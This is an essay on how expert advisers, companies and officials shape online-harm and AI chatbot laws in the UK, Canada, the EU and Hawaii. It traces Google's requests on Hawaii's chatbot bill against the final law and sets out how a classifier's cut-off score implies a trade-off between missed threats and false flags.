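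Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology answers to a board made up mostly of MPs and peers. Its staff publish short briefings checked by outside specialists. The briefings don't recommend policy, and it is hard to trace any particular clause to them. The Law Commission, whose members the government appoints, has had a more visible effect. It publicly recommended a new offence of threatening communications in 2021, and Parliament enacted one as section 181 of the Online Safety Act.

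The Government of Canada (2022) announced an advisory group on online safety, with experts chosen by the minister. It asked the group how to design a law on harmful content and how to use the responses to an earlier public consultation. The group held nine workshops that year, and the government published summaries that didn't attribute comments to individuals. In 2021 ministers had proposed making platforms remove several kinds of illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint. Workshop participants favoured a broader duty to manage risk. The 2024 bill included such a duty and kept the 24-hour rule for only two kinds of content. The change can't be credited to the group alone, because many people had made the same criticism of the 2021 proposal in the consultation.

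The department wrote to the 12 members again in February 2026 about age limits and the risks of chatbots, according to Patriquin (2026). The minister, Marc Miller, announced in March that he had reconvened them (Government of Canada, 2026), and said in April that he would leave it to them to weigh in on whether the new bill should cover chatbots. Emily Laidlaw, Taylor Owen and Lianna McDonald, who heads a child-protection charity, all said publicly that it should (rdnewsNOW, *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots*, 2026), and Bill C-34 does cover chatbots.

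The members agreed less about age limits. McDonald wanted children kept off social media until they were older, while Laidlaw was open to careful limits for much younger children. Owen proposed a restriction that would last only until a regulator existed and companies had shown that they complied. The ban in Bill C-34, which lets services earn an exemption, looks much like Owen's proposal, though nobody has said where it came from. Most members in 2022 were scholars of law, media and extremism or advocates for vulnerable groups. They can advise well on what a bill should cover, but a committee that wants to know how often a classifier will fail also needs engineers.

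The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel that works mostly after enactment. The European Commission selects its members, who must be independent of AI companies and publicly declare their interests. They advise the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models and can alert it when one seems to pose a serious risk across the Union. Under the same Act, the AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs to draft a code of practice for general-purpose models. They published three drafts for comment before the final version in July 2025, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess.

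Technical standards bodies produce the most exact text but are the least open channel. National organisations usually nominate the committee members, many of whom work for companies that will have to follow the standard. Committees commonly meet in private and sell the finished document. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's highest court ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing standards that form part of EU law. In China, the committee TC260 wrote the pass marks for harmful AI output that later became a national standard.

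### Google and Hawaii's chatbot bill

Companies know their own systems best, but they also have money at stake in the definitions. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All resembled a recent Oregon law but were easier on companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into other services. The bills also limited who could sue. Their extra rules for children applied only when a company knew or was reasonably certain that a user was a minor, or when the minor held an account.

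Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role in writing them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that includes Google, said he hadn't seen a model bill, and that Google had been consistent in telling lawmakers what it wanted, provision by provision. He also objected to the rules on minors because he thought they could push companies into checking everybody's age.

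Readers can follow Google's requests through the legislature in Hawaii's records. In written testimony dated 10 February, Google supported the bill and gave a reason for nearly every change it wanted. That testimony is in the same file as the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). The governor signed the final version of the bill on 14 July (Green (2026), in *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*).

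| What Google asked for | What became law |
|---|---|
| Reminders every three hours instead of every hour, to match California and New York | Hourly reminders for users whom the operator knows to be minors, unless a disclaimer stays on the screen |
| A definition of "user" that leaves out guests without an account | Account holders only |
| No coverage of AI features inside products such as Google Maps and Google Docs | A new term, "AI companion", for systems that simulate a continuing relationship |
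| Removal of a clause that Google read as letting individuals sue | No private lawsuits under this law |

The Senate committees first accepted the three-hour interval, but negotiators from the two chambers restored the hourly one in April. Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026) lists the committees' amendments without attributing any to a witness. It explains that the committees wanted to remove vague or duplicative provisions and to match other states' laws. Several amendments coincide with Google's requests, but that doesn't prove Google caused them. Some of the requests were also sensible, since a warning that Google Maps isn't human, for example, would protect nobody.

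Google asked the committees to delete a provision, calling it duplicative and "not technically feasible". The committees deleted what appears to be the same provision, on the grounds that it was duplicative. It required operators to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. California's SB 243 already required such a protocol, so an independent engineer could have asked why a company that met California's rule could not meet Hawaii's. Hawaii's final law requires reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from encouraging a user to seriously injure somebody else, but it has no equivalent requirement for encouraging suicide. Operators must still refer suicidal users to a crisis service and report any protocols they have against replies that encourage suicide.

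The state's attorney general also changed the text. She warned that "sexually objectify" was undefined and might be unconstitutionally vague, and suggested defining it as making sexual comments directed at a user's body or appearance. The law uses almost exactly those words. Aidgentic, a small local firm that builds applications on other companies' models, had less success. It said it couldn't guarantee how those models would behave and wanted their developers to be liable. The law instead protects a model's developer from liability for a companion that a third party builds with the model.

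### Safeguards against interested advice

Because Hawaii publishes testimony, anyone can compare Google's list with the final law. A committee report could make that comparison unnecessary by naming who proposed each amendment. Experts should also disclose who employs them and who funds their work. This applies to professors and nonprofits as well as companies, since an advocate may have built a career on arguing for one answer.

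Disclosure doesn't help a legislator who can't judge whether a technical claim is true. To judge that, the committee needs an expert with no stake in the answer, or two with opposing stakes. In testimony collected by the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), the consumer protection office that would enforce the state's law requested $450,000 for a technologist, an attorney and an investigator. The technologist would help the office understand AI systems and draft subpoenas. Its lawyers were already reading the text closely, and pointed out in March that an amended bill defined "sensitive data" and "personal data" but never used either term. The final act contains no money for the three positions.

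When experts disagree, a committee can ask them to agree on a test. In Utah, Haas said sites could locate VPN users, while EFF said they could locate only some of them. The state could have asked volunteers to open 1,000 VPN connections, half of them from inside Utah, and counted how many a commercial location service placed correctly. Both sides would have had to say beforehand what result would change their minds.

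Published test sets would also make claims about chatbots easier to check. A regulator could publish most of its boundary cases with the agreed answers, so that small companies can test themselves and critics can object to bad answers. It should withhold some cases and replace those regularly. Outsiders should be able to propose additions, because novelists and staff at domestic violence shelters will think of messages that engineers and lawyers would not.

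### Where expertise runs out

Experts can measure how consistently people apply a definition and how often software gets it wrong, but they can't determine how much lawful speech a society should give up for a given gain in safety. The right cut-off score for the software depends on both the error rates and that trade-off, as some simple algebra shows.

Suppose a classifier gives each message a probability *p* of being a real threat, and that the probabilities are accurate. Let *M* be the harm of missing a threat and *F* the harm of flagging an innocent message. Flagging does less harm on average than ignoring the message if

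*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A company that flags only messages scoring above 0.80 is therefore treating a false flag as four times as bad as a missed threat. With a cut-off of 0.02, it would be treating a missed threat as 49 times as bad as a false flag. The first ratio is strange if a flag leads to a crisis referral, and the second could be alarming if it leads to a police visit.

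Researchers can inform the choice of ratio, for example by measuring how often police visits go badly or how many people stop confiding in a chatbot once they know it may report them. But a murdered woman's father and a lawyer for wrongly arrested users could accept all of these findings and still choose different cut-offs. In a democracy, elected officials should settle that disagreement because voters can remove them.

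Technical choices often determine what counts as dangerous speech before any elected official notices. An engineer may have picked a threshold of 0.80 because it was the default. Tech Policy Press makes a related argument about Google's proposals for governing AI, which treat some harms as exceptional enough to need a new institution and leave the rest largely to existing law. Whoever sorts the harms influences which ones lawmakers regulate.

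Google argued for leaving guests out of the definition of "user" in Hawaii's bill because operators could meet the bill's requirements only for people who had logged in. That is plausible for parental controls but not true of crisis referrals, since a chatbot can show a hotline number to anyone who types. Under the final wording, the protocol for answering suicidal messages covers only people with an account. The gap may be small, because the law defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions, but software can recognise returning guests too.

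The definition of "AI companion" also requires the system to ask unprompted questions about emotions and to sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A company whose chatbot never asks about emotions unprompted could argue that none of the duties apply to it, including the one on encouraging violence. Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep* (2026) records that negotiators added both that definition and that duty in their final draft, which came after the committee hearings. They also made a one-word change that the report doesn't list. The House's version of the bill defined an operator as someone who "develops or makes available" a service, but the final law says "develops and makes available", which may exclude a business that only resells another firm's companion.

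Legislators can't vote on every cut-off and conjunction, but they can require companies to give the regulator each cut-off they use, with the rates of missed threats and false flags it produces. They can also ask their experts for options instead of a recommendation, because an engineer who tells a committee that 0.80 is the right cut-off has already made the political choice for it. For example, an engineer could present three cut-offs and estimate how many threats each would miss and how many innocent users it would flag, so that the committee can vote on them.
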